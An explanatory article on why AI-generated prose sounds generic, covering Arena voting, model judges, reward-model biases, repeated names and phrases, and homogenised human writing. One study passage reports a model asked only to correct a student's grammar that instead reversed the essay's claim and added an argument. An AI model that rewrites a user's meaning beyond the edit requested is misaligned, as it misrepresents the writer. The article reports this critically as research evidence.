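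In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant's answer began by assuring them that they were not broken. OpenAI praises the new model for leaving this out, but the new answer still opens with the point that people who struggle there don't usually have anything wrong with them. Near its end, the old answer described two possibilities as "very different problems", and the new one ends with "Those are very different SF problems." OpenAI chose both pairs of answers, so they are poor evidence of how much the writing improved, but they show that a model can gain better details and keep the same formulas.

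Writing has not since become a headline priority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a later flagship model, opens by listing computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work as the model's leading strengths. Progress in most of these areas is easier to measure than progress in writing, because code, for example, can be tested by running it, whereas a reader has to judge whether a paragraph has improved.

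## Why average scores rate generic prose highly

Developers measure the quality of a model's writing by averaging ratings from members of the public or from other language models. Prose that experts dislike can score well with both.

### Ten experts among a hundred readers

Suppose 90 ordinary readers and 10 experts compare AI text with human text, and each group votes as it did on prompted models in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment.

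| Readers | Number | Share choosing the AI text | Votes for the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 56.0% | 50.4 |
| Expert | 10 | 17.3% | 1.7 |
| All | 100 | 52.1% | 52.1 |

The AI text wins with about 52 per cent of the votes, although the experts reject it 83 per cent of the time. If all ten experts had chosen the human text, the AI text would still have won with 50.4 per cent.

If experts make up a fraction *e* of the voters, the AI text's share of the vote is 0.56 − 0.387*e*, which falls below half only when *e* is more than about 0.155, or nearly one voter in six. These figures are based on majority verdicts, which exaggerate preferences. The estimates for single votes are 57 per cent for non-experts and 27 per cent for experts. With those estimates, the AI text gets 54 per cent of the vote when a tenth of the voters are experts, and its share falls below half only when experts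 are almost a quarter of the voters.

Collecting more votes doesn't help, because a million votes in the same proportions would give the same 52 per cent with a smaller margin of error. A hundred readers who all thought the texts about equally good could also produce 52 per cent, so a developer who sees only the total can't tell whether readers were indifferent or sharply divided.

### How Arena ranks models on creative writing

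Arena (2026), a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, publishes a much-used ranking of AI models. A visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. On 22 November 2026, its creative-writing ranking listed 425 models. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1,525 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,521.

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the points come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that

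probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. These work like Elo ratings in chess. On the Elo scale, a 4-point lead means winning about 50.6 per cent of votes, and first place's 43-point lead over fifteenth means winning about 56 per cent.

For a category such as creative writing, Arena applies the same method to the conversations in that category alone. According to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, which introduced the category in 2024, a language model sorts the conversations using a checklist of four signs, such as a need for imagination or for emotional expression. A request for a humorously sarcastic thank-you email qualifies, though a request for an ordinary one doesn't. The category also includes jokes, explanations of memes and philosophical questions. When Arena checked the sorter against another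 model's labels, it had identified nearly 97 per cent of the creative requests, but a third of those it marked as creative were something else.

Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It turns a tenth of these chats into comparisons between two random models. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias so that neither would affect the scores.

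Arena's ranking reflects some differences in prose quality. In November, GPT-4.5, which Sam Altman acknowledged was a better writer than GPT-5.2, ranked 71st, while the high-effort version of GPT-5.2 ranked 145th. Some of Arena's voters evidently agreed with the people who complained to OpenAI.

### Habits that cost a model nothing

The formula uses only the difference between two models' strengths. If every model has a habit that lowers its strength by the same amount, such as ending each story with a moral, the reductions cancel and no score changes. All 425 entrants are models, so none of them can lose to a human writer who lacks the habit. Chakrabarty and Dhillon could detect the experts' dislike of prompted prose because their experiment included human writers.

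Repetition by a single model is also free. Over N votes, a model's expected share of wins is

(1/N) × Σ P(reader n prefers answer aₙ to answer bₙ)

where aₙ is the model's answer in vote n and bₙ is its opponent's. Each term involves one answer from each side, and no term compares a model's answer with the ones it gave other people. If a model replaced a hundred different stories with one equally appealing story told a hundred times, its score would stay the same.

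If readers slightly prefer familiar text, a model can gain votes by repeating itself. Suppose one model always ends a story about a soldier's return with his dog recognising him, while its rival uses that ending half the time and otherwise uses less common endings that are just as good. Readers split evenly when both stories end with the dog, and choose the dog 55 per cent of the time when the endings differ. The repetitive model wins 52.5 per cent of votes overall. That is a lead of 17 points on the chess scale, more than the 7 points between first and fourth place in November.

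Arena draws new models after each vote, and a frequent voter who might have tired of a stock phrase can't vote against it when both answers contain it. Voters in one-to-one chats are an exception because they have already read several answers in the same conversation. They leaned towards the company whose model they had been reading. That may be because people choose models they like, or because a similar voice fits the conversation better. The correction removes the effect from the scores in either case.

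Arena can also adjust for a few features of style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms to the rating formula for the length of an answer and for its headers, bold type and lists. If long answers tend to win, the length term accounts for that advantage, so the model gets no credit for it. Length mattered most. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. None of these features concerns phrasing. A term for clichés would be easy to add, but it would capture only how voters react to a cliché in one answer, and clichés bother readers mostly because they recur across many answers.

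### A model judge that gave AI stories full marks

Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers and developers often use language models as judges instead. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared one such judge, Meta's Llama 3.3, with human readers. The study used 100 stories that people had posted to a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and 20 stories from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge and 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects of creativity, without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the average ratings for six of the 11 aspects.

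| Aspect | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 aspects, and every difference was statistically significant. The volunteers' ratings differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories. So the volunteers mostly saw little difference between the AI and human stories, and they didn't prefer the human ones.

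The judge also gave every AI story full marks on six of the aspects, including originality and creativity, so a developer could not use those scores to choose between two models or two drafts.

The judge's ratings of the human stories agreed only weakly with people's ratings. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, on which 0 means no relation between two rankings and 1 means the same order. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was only 0.01 for surprise. When people called a story creative, they also tended to find it novel, surprising and valuable, whereas the judge's creativity scores followed elaboration most closely. The judge also tended to score a story higher on every aspect, even surprise and originality, when the wording was easier for it to predict.

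The study has several weaknesses. Each story had only about two human ratings, and the human and AI stories answered different prompts. More seriously, 91 per cent of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and the researchers offered every story in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was rating a machine's sentences. That could by itself explain why the two sets seemed so alike.

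Llama 3.3 is also an old model, but newer models writing a different kind of text give a similar result. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that model judges preferred sections of research papers by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to sections by human experts in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons. The judges could be right, since a model may well explain a method more clearly than a researcher does. A preference for AI text is a fault only when informed people who read the same text disagree.

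Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training barely changed how much a judge model leaned towards predictable stories. They also cite research in which judge models favoured answers from related models. A company that grades its new model with its previous one may therefore be measuring how closely the two are related rather than how good the answers are.

### What reward models overvalue

The scoring model in RLHF, usually called a reward model, has more influence than a judge in a study because the language model is trained to get high scores from it. Reward models are also used in public rankings. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announces a service, launched in July, that ranks models using reward models based on millions of votes from Arena users.

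*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four reward models and three general models acting as judges overvalue length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote those versions to remove it, so that both texts in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

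A specific answer about the benefits of exercise might say that exercise reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. A vague answer might say that it helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. The reward models disagreed with the human majority most often on vague answers and jargon-filled answers. For each type, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. Across all the tests, they disagreed in 39.4 per cent of cases.

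The results for the other features are less uniform. The models chose the answer in list form 89.5 per cent of the time, but people also preferred lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. People chose the flattering answer about 50 per cent of the time, and reward models chose it about as often. The general models chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

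Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, the human raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one contained a list, 65.5 per cent. The researchers suspect that the reward models learned these modest preferences as rules. Retraining the models on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse reduced the disagreement only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

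These tests complicate the idea that generic prose scores well because ordinary people like it. Vagueness is very close to what the creative writers called lack of specificity and the copy-editors called low density. The public mostly agreed with the editors, while the reward models' scores favored the opposite choices. GPT-5 also failed to find the passages that copy-editors had marked, which also suggests that model judgments differ from those of editors.

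### Novelty and sense

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked which qualities experts vote for and which the crowd votes for. They started from a common definition in psychology, that creative work must be both new and appropriate. They hired 26 professional writers to read fiction passages from *The New Yorker* and by language models, and to judge whether selected phrases made sense by themselves, fit the passage and were original. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

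Rare wording was a poor guide to creativity. About 91 per cent of the phrases in the rarest quarter, judged by how common their wording was in the models' training data, did not strike the writers as creative. GPT-5 wrote of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", which is unusual, though a reader thought it didn't fit. By contrast, the plain words "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" impressed a reader in context. Programs that score creativity by counting unusual phrases do not capture this difference. In the study of the Reddit stories, Tutone and colleagues found almost no relation between one such score and people's ratings of creativity.

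Saakyan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a few of the writers' judgments as examples and had it count original phrases and ill-fitting phrases in two sets of 450 comparisons. In one set, experts had compared trained writers' imitations of famous authors with models' imitations. In the other, Arena's users had compared answers from pairs of models. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the text with more phrases of that kind was more likely to be preferred.

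| What GPT-5 counted | Experts | Arena's users |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrases | 1.88 | 1.24 (borderline) |
| Phrases that don't fit the passage | 0.95 (no clear effect) | 0.77 |

Original phrases clearly predicted the experts' choices but only marginally predicted the crowd's. Ill-fitting phrases made the crowd less likely to choose a text but had no visible effect on the experts' choices. A model trained on the crowd's votes would therefore gain little from an original phrase and lose something from an ill-fitting one, so it would have reason to prefer conventional phrasing.

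The evidence for that contrast is thin, however. The two estimates for originality are so uncertain that the gap between them could easily be chance. The two groups also made different comparisons. The experts chose between human and AI writing, while the crowd chose between the writing of two AI models, which may not differ much in originality. And the experts surely do care whether a phrase fits. When the professional writers called a phrase original, they almost always said it fitted as well. GPT-5 was much worse at finding ill-fitting phrases than original ones, and Saakyan and colleagues think this explains why its counts failed to predict what experts chose.

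### Votes that record no preference

Averaging ratings also treats each one as an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings used in RLHF don't express one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people will answer questions on which they have no view, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and may form a different one a week later.

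Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored the same material more than once. In one public collection of chatbot ratings, a participant scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the rater probably had no preference to measure. They selected those cases for being inconsistent, so the 25 don't show how common such ratings are overall. In a second collection, on how harmful various requests are, dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of the requests.

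Generic prose can win an average vote if readers without an opinion fall back on a cue such as familiarity. Suppose 60 readers in 100 have no real preference between two stories and pick the more familiar one 55 per cent of the time, while the other 40 have a preference and pick the less familiar one 55 per cent of the time. The familiar story gets 33 votes from the first group and 18 from the second, and wins by 51 to 49, even though most of the readers with an opinion wanted the other story. If the first group guessed at random instead, their votes would split evenly and only pull the result towards 50 per cent.

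We don't know whether this happens with prose. Ghafouri and colleagues studied chat and harm ratings, and accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Stable preferences are harder to assume when readers compare two competent openings to a short story. The ordinary readers in the imitation experiment agreed with one another barely more than chance, which could mean that they had firm but different tastes or that many had no firm preference. Showing some readers the same pair again a week later would help show which explanation is right.

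### Whether the average is the right target

Averaging scores is reasonable because most people who use a general assistant are not critics and want an email, a summary or a bedtime story that reads easily. If 90 readers in 100 lean towards clear, familiar prose, a company that gave them what an MFA workshop admires would serve them badly. Arena argues that the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion".

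Expert taste is also one taste among several, and an ordinary reader who is moved by a poem has not made a mistake. The MFA readers may have acquired their taste in similar workshops, and the copy-editors could hardly agree on which texts were slop. A developer replacing the crowd with experts would have to choose which experts, and a novelist's idea of a good sentence would not suit an instruction manual.

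These are strong reasons to count ordinary people's votes, but they don't justify every average score. A reward model that scores vague answers above specific ones doesn't represent the public, because the public preferred the specific ones. Voters haven't approved of repetition either, since they were asked whether they liked one story, not whether they would like to read another one much like it. The voter is also usually the person who requested the text, whereas an article or a report has readers who never asked for it.

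The defence is also weaker where the text can be tailored to the reader. In the example of the 100 readers, giving everyone the AI text satisfies about 52 of them, and giving everyone the human text satisfies 48. Giving the ordinary readers the AI text and the experts the human text would satisfy 50.4 + 8.3, or about 59. The gain is modest, but the ordinary readers lose nothing. An assistant with a record of its user's tastes could do this for letters and bedtime stories. But every reader of a newspaper article or a novel gets the same text, so an editor still has to decide whose taste to write for.

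## Sameness across many AI texts

Readers who vote on or rate texts judge them one at a time, so they miss faults that appear only across many texts. A heroine called Elara doesn't make a story worse, but an editor who finds that name in twenty of a hundred submissions will notice the repetition. Researchers measure this sameness by collecting a large batch of texts and counting what recurs, such as names, phrases or plots.

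### Characters who share a name

Names are easy to count because two names either match or they don't. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 language models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each prompt supplied five pictograms, as an image or a list of words, that the story had to include in order.

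Their measure, the Slop Ratio, is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a batch share a name:

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

N is the number of named characters, and cᵢ is how many of them have name *i*. Suppose a batch has ten characters, of whom four are called Elara, two are called Elias and four have unique names. The Elaras add 4 × 3 = 12 to the sum, the Eliases add 2 × 1 = 2 and the others add nothing. Dividing 14 by 10 × 9 gives about 0.16. Skobelev and colleagues' measure of repetition, C, works the same way, except that the Slop Ratio never pairs a character with itself.

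When the models had no special instructions about names, the average Slop Ratio was 7.3 per cent. The study's stories had about 1.3 named characters each, so an anthology of about fifteen stories would have twenty characters. Those characters form 190 pairs, and about 14 of the pairs would have matching names. Fewer than 14 characters can produce that many matches, since six characters called Elara already form 15 matching pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of characters, so at the same rate five characters would produce less than one match on average, while a hundred would produce about 360.

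On average, a model gave its favourite name to more than a fifth of its characters. The Slop Ratio ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano to 18.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Most models in the study, including these two, are small and cheap, so the average may not hold for the leading assistants. The average also excludes Llama 3.3, which used proper names in only 12 per cent of its stories.

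Some repetition is natural, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open how much to expect in a collection of human fiction. They compared the names of the models' characters with registers of real people. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but 16.6 per cent of the generated characters had it, compared with 0.7 per cent of newborns. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names was among the top five in the register. Novelists don't choose names in proportion to births, so the comparison is rough, but the models were clearly not just copying popular names.

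The models also favoured different character names. Gemma 3 favoured Tiber, Qwen 3.6 Elara and Ministral 3 Elias. The Slop Ratio compares each model's characters only with one another, so a reader whose stories came from several models would probably find fewer matches than the average suggests.

Phrases can be counted in the same way. Mozo Quesada and colleagues examined the first four words of sentences. For the median model, the most common story opening began between 2.7 and 4.4 per cent of stories, depending on the language. For one model, the figure was 22 per cent. Human reviewers classed 94 per cent of the 80 most frequent sentence openings in English and Spanish as slop, and the rest as genre conventions such as "once upon a time".

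### Denying one thing to assert another

Corrective framing means denying one description to assert another, as in "It's not X, it's Y". The classical name for a speaker's self-correction is epanorthosis. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) traces it to Roman oratory. Cicero, attacking the conspirator Catiline, told the Senate, "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in the first century, thought such self-corrections made a speaker seem less calculating to a judge.

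The "not X but Y" construction is useful when readers might believe X. A doctor who writes that a tablet treats the pain, not the infection, may stop a patient from abandoning a course of antibiotics. Boggia's example of the machine version is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The thing is a course, so the denial corrects no mistake and is there only to make the second description sound grander.

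Boggia counted three forms of the figure ("not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y") in human writing and in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. The table gives the number per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Human writing | Claude models | Claude's rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
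| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Claude used the figure about twice as often as people did in speeches, but about a fifth as often in informal answers, where people freely correct themselves. Boggia concludes that the models fail to match their use of the figure to the genre, rather than overusing it everywhere.

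The evidence is weak. Only the results for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches were by Lincoln, Jefferson and others of their eras, so some of the difference could be due to period. The counting program may also have inflated the human rates. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82 per cent of the cases it found in machine text were real, compared with 17 per cent in human text. If the English version makes the same error, Claude's true excess in speeches is larger than the table shows, and its shortfall elsewhere may be smaller.

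*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,744 papers on natural language processing (NLP) from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. NLP is the branch of computing that deals with human language. The table gives uses per 1,000 words.

| Wording | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 |
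| not only X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 |

"Rather than" became about seven times as common. "X, not Y" probably became roughly ten times as common, after adjusting for false matches. Only 38 per cent of its matches in the 2019 papers were real, compared with 94 per cent in 2026. "Instead of" and "as opposed to", which mean almost the same as "rather than", became rarer, so researchers haven't started making more contrasts of every kind.

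These results help explain why Boggia found so little excess in most genres. Boggia's program searched for "not X but Y" and similar phrases, which rose only modestly in the NLP papers, and didn't count "rather than".

Zamaraeva and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest, to see how they write without a human co-author. The original 2019 papers used "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words. In the generated versions, GPT-4o, from 2024, used it 0.08 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times. Claude Opus 5.5 used it 0.75 times on a smaller set of papers, whose originals used it 0.07 times. Heavy use of the phrase therefore seems fairly recent, at least in OpenAI's models.

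Training on people's preferences could have encouraged the habit. In two public collections of human ratings, an answer containing "rather than" had 1.24 and 1.37 times the odds of being chosen over another answer to the same request, after adjusting for length. Raters may take the contrast as a sign of care and precision. But Tülu 3, the only open model that Zamaraeva and colleagues could follow through its training, used the phrase rarely, and no more after preference training than before. Its training method evidently didn't produce the habit, and the developers of the models that do have it haven't published their methods.

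### How acceptable sentences add up

Two of the researchers on the NLP study, both experienced reviewers, judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from, and marked each one that annoyed them. One was annoyed by 11.5 per cent of the uses in a random sample from 2026 and 1.6 per cent of those from 2019. The other was annoyed by 8.3 per cent of the 2026 uses and none from 2019. Even in 2026, each reader accepted roughly nine uses in ten.

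A paper contains several uses, however. If each one annoys a reader with probability p, independently of the others, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The median paper from 2026 used the phrase six times. With p at 0.115, the chance that at least one of those uses would annoy the reader is 1 − 0.885⁶, or about 52 per cent. Zamaraeva and colleagues made this calculation for every paper and estimated that 51 per cent of the 2026 papers contained a use that would annoy the first reader, and 42 per cent contained one that would annoy the second. For the 2019 papers, the figures were about 1 per cent for the first reader and close to zero for the second.

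The two readers seldom objected to the same sentences. In the random sample from 2026, 116 uses annoyed at least one of them, but only 13 annoyed both. The editors who marked slop in news articles and answers also disagreed about individual texts. But the two NLP reviewers agreed completely about which year's papers were worse, which suggests that the complaint is not just a matter of taste. If one reader is bothered by one use in ten and another by a different one in ten, both will find something to dislike in most papers.

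Another model rated how favourably each sentence presented its two sides, on a scale from −2 to +2. In the uses that annoyed the reviewers, the author's choice scored about two points above the rejected alternative, compared with about one point in the others. One example is "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", since nobody would choose artifacts. In about a fifth of the acceptable uses, the rejected alternative scored higher, for instance where the authors conceded a limitation. The reviewers were also often annoyed when authors denied a claim that nobody had made, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism".

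Both reviewers were co-authors who expected the recent papers to annoy them more. They couldn't see the source of each sentence, so they couldn't mark it down because of its date, but a reviewer who dislikes "rather than" may have been watching for it throughout.

### Where the figure of 12 times comes from

Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-6 Astra uses corrective framing about 12 times as often as people do. It comes from *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a September study for Graphite, a digital marketing agency. The study compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. The figure combines several wordings, including "rather than", "not just", "not simply" and "does not", and is adjusted for text length.

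Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, adds that every model received a single fixed prompt, with no instruction to imitate human authors or avoid known habits. The figure therefore describes what GPT-6 Astra does by default when it writes web articles. Some of the gap may also have little to do with contrast, because a model that avoids contractions will write "does not" more often than a blogger who writes "doesn't".

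The choice of human writing used for comparison matters just as much. In NLP papers that GPT-6 Sol wrote from existing titles and abstracts, "rather than" was 18 times as common as in the originals for papers from 2019, but only about twice as common for papers from 2026. The gap was smaller because the phrase was about ten times as common in the 2026 originals as in the 2019 ones. A multiple of 12 is believable against writing from before ChatGPT, but it would be much smaller against what people publish now, often with a model's help.

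AI models don't all share the same habits. Druck found that 65 per cent of the words and phrases that models overuse were specific to one company's models. Claude Opus 5 wrote comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people, while Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured intensifiers such as "absolutely". Some multiples are large partly because people hardly ever use the phrase. The October update, Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), found that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote "rather than simply" 32 times as often as people did, but the phrase would still be rare in any one article if human writers seldom use it.

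The same work shows how quickly these habits change. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88 per cent less often than the human writers, and Claude Opus 5.5 used them 99 per cent less often than Claude Opus 5. But Graphite still found 2,548 overused words and patterns in Opus 5.5, only 4 per cent fewer than in Opus 5. A reader who has learned the signs of older models may therefore not recognise text from newer ones, even though it can be about as repetitive.

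### Grammar beneath the phrases

Some differences are harder to see than a favourite phrase. Boggia describes a study by Alex Reinhart and colleagues that found systematic differences between matched human and machine texts in grammatical and rhetorical features, such as those linguists use to tell genres apart. The gap was larger for models trained to follow instructions than for base models, and it persisted in bigger models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, the researchers wanted to examine more models before drawing firm conclusions about the effect of instruction training.

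According to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), the most capable recent models also overuse constructions known to be hard to read, including rare sequences of words, verbs made from nouns ("to gate a release") and inanimate subjects ("the data tells a story"). The excess was smaller in essays and varied between models.

A word or phrase can be rare in human writing but common in a model's, as "goblin" was for a while in ChatGPT's, and only someone who has read many of the model's texts will recognise it as a formula. Predictable wording therefore doesn't fully explain why AI prose is generic.

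### Plots, and models from different companies

AI-generated stories can also have similar plots. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite *Echoes in AI* (2025), in which Weijia Xu and colleagues estimated that plots vary seven to nine times as much in human writing as in model output. A familiar example is the lighthouse keeper called Elias, who probably appears so often largely because of post-training. The lack of plot variety matters more than the repeated names, which take a second to change, because changing a plot means writing a different story.

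Models from different companies also repeat one another. The lighthouse stories came from four companies' models, and some sentence openings recur across models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that all 20 models they studied used the most common Spanish phrase for marking a turn in a story, and 19 used the most common French one. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. If that is right, someone tired of one assistant's ideas will gain less than they expect by switching to another.

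There is also good evidence that the models' styles differ. Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a program to tell which of five models had written a text, and it was right 97.1 per cent of the time, according to Fast Company Middle East. An analysis in Scientific American used a standard method for identifying authors from their most common words and found that ChatGPT and Gemini have distinct styles.

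Both findings can be true. A program can tell two authors apart by small, consistent differences that a human reader may not notice, such as how often each uses "of" or "that". Two models can also tell the same story in different words, as a single model, OLMo 3 Think, did from one attempt to the next. So the evidence for convergence between companies is stronger for ideas and plots than for vocabulary, where Druck found that most of the overused phrases belonged to one company.

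### When people write with a model

People who write with a model's help may also produce more similar work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first experiments. Padmakumar and He found that essays on the same questions varied less across authors when people wrote them with an instruction-following model. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence when people used a model to generate ideas, though each person felt more productive.

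Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked whether the model also changes the meaning of what people write. They had 100 Americans each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. In the second group, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves, and the rest had the model write much or all of it.

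The heavy users were about 69 per cent more likely than the people who had no model to write an essay that took no side. They also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Pronouns were half as common in essays written with a model, and adjectives were a third more common. On a map that places essays with similar content close together, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while the others were widely spread. People who used the model only for advice or information wrote essays much like those of people who had none.

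Abdulhai and colleagues randomised access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, so some of the neutral essays may accurately reflect their writers' views. The study also used a language model to identify which essays were neutral.

Abdulhai and colleagues' second experiment avoids the problem of choice. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

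The students changed their essays little, and their revisions moved the essays in different directions on the map. The models made much larger changes and moved nearly all the essays in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in vocabulary with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two texts use the same words equally often and grows as their word use differs. The students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3. Of the three models, Claude Haiku stayed closest to the originals, and its revisions averaged 0.476.

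Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent. One student had argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. It also added a hopeful point that the student hadn't made, that the country should wait until it could use the cars efficiently.

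The essays were all on one topic, and the three models are small ones that their developers have since replaced. Larger models may be better at following an instruction to correct only the grammar. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a model can make different people's writing more alike when each person asks only for help with a draft.

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. The conference prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but detection software classed 21 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated. For about 9,000 papers with one human and one AI review, the AI reviews' scores were one point higher on average. The AI reviews also focused less on a paper's clarity and importance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work. Differences between papers can't explain these gaps, because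 both reviews concerned the same paper, but errors by the detection software might explain some of them.

### Drift in speech and scientific prose

People may also pick up a model's habits without using it to write. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez et al., 2024) examined about 737,000 hours of unscripted conversation from podcasts. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The study used other words to estimate how common these would have been without ChatGPT. In a separate experiment with 496 people, a short chat with a bot led participants to use its preferred words, even after a distracting task.

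These results are about single words, and people have always borrowed words from what they read and hear. A new word doesn't by itself make speech less varied. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a broader study from the University of Southern California, which found that writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media became much less diverse after ChatGPT's release. But the linguist Tom Juzek, interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, cautions that it is hard to show what causes a change in language.

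Scientific papers are the best place to look, because they carry dates and exist in great numbers. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed the titles and abstracts of 638,937 preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review, in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. For each feature of the prose, they fitted the equation

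yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃Tₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the feature's average in month *t*, and β₁ is its trend before ChatGPT. Iₜ switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022, so β₂ measures any sudden jump. Tₜ counts the months since then, so β₃ measures how much the trend changed. εₜ is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Estimating β₁ and β₃ separately shows whether a change that was already under way simply continued, or sped up or reversed.

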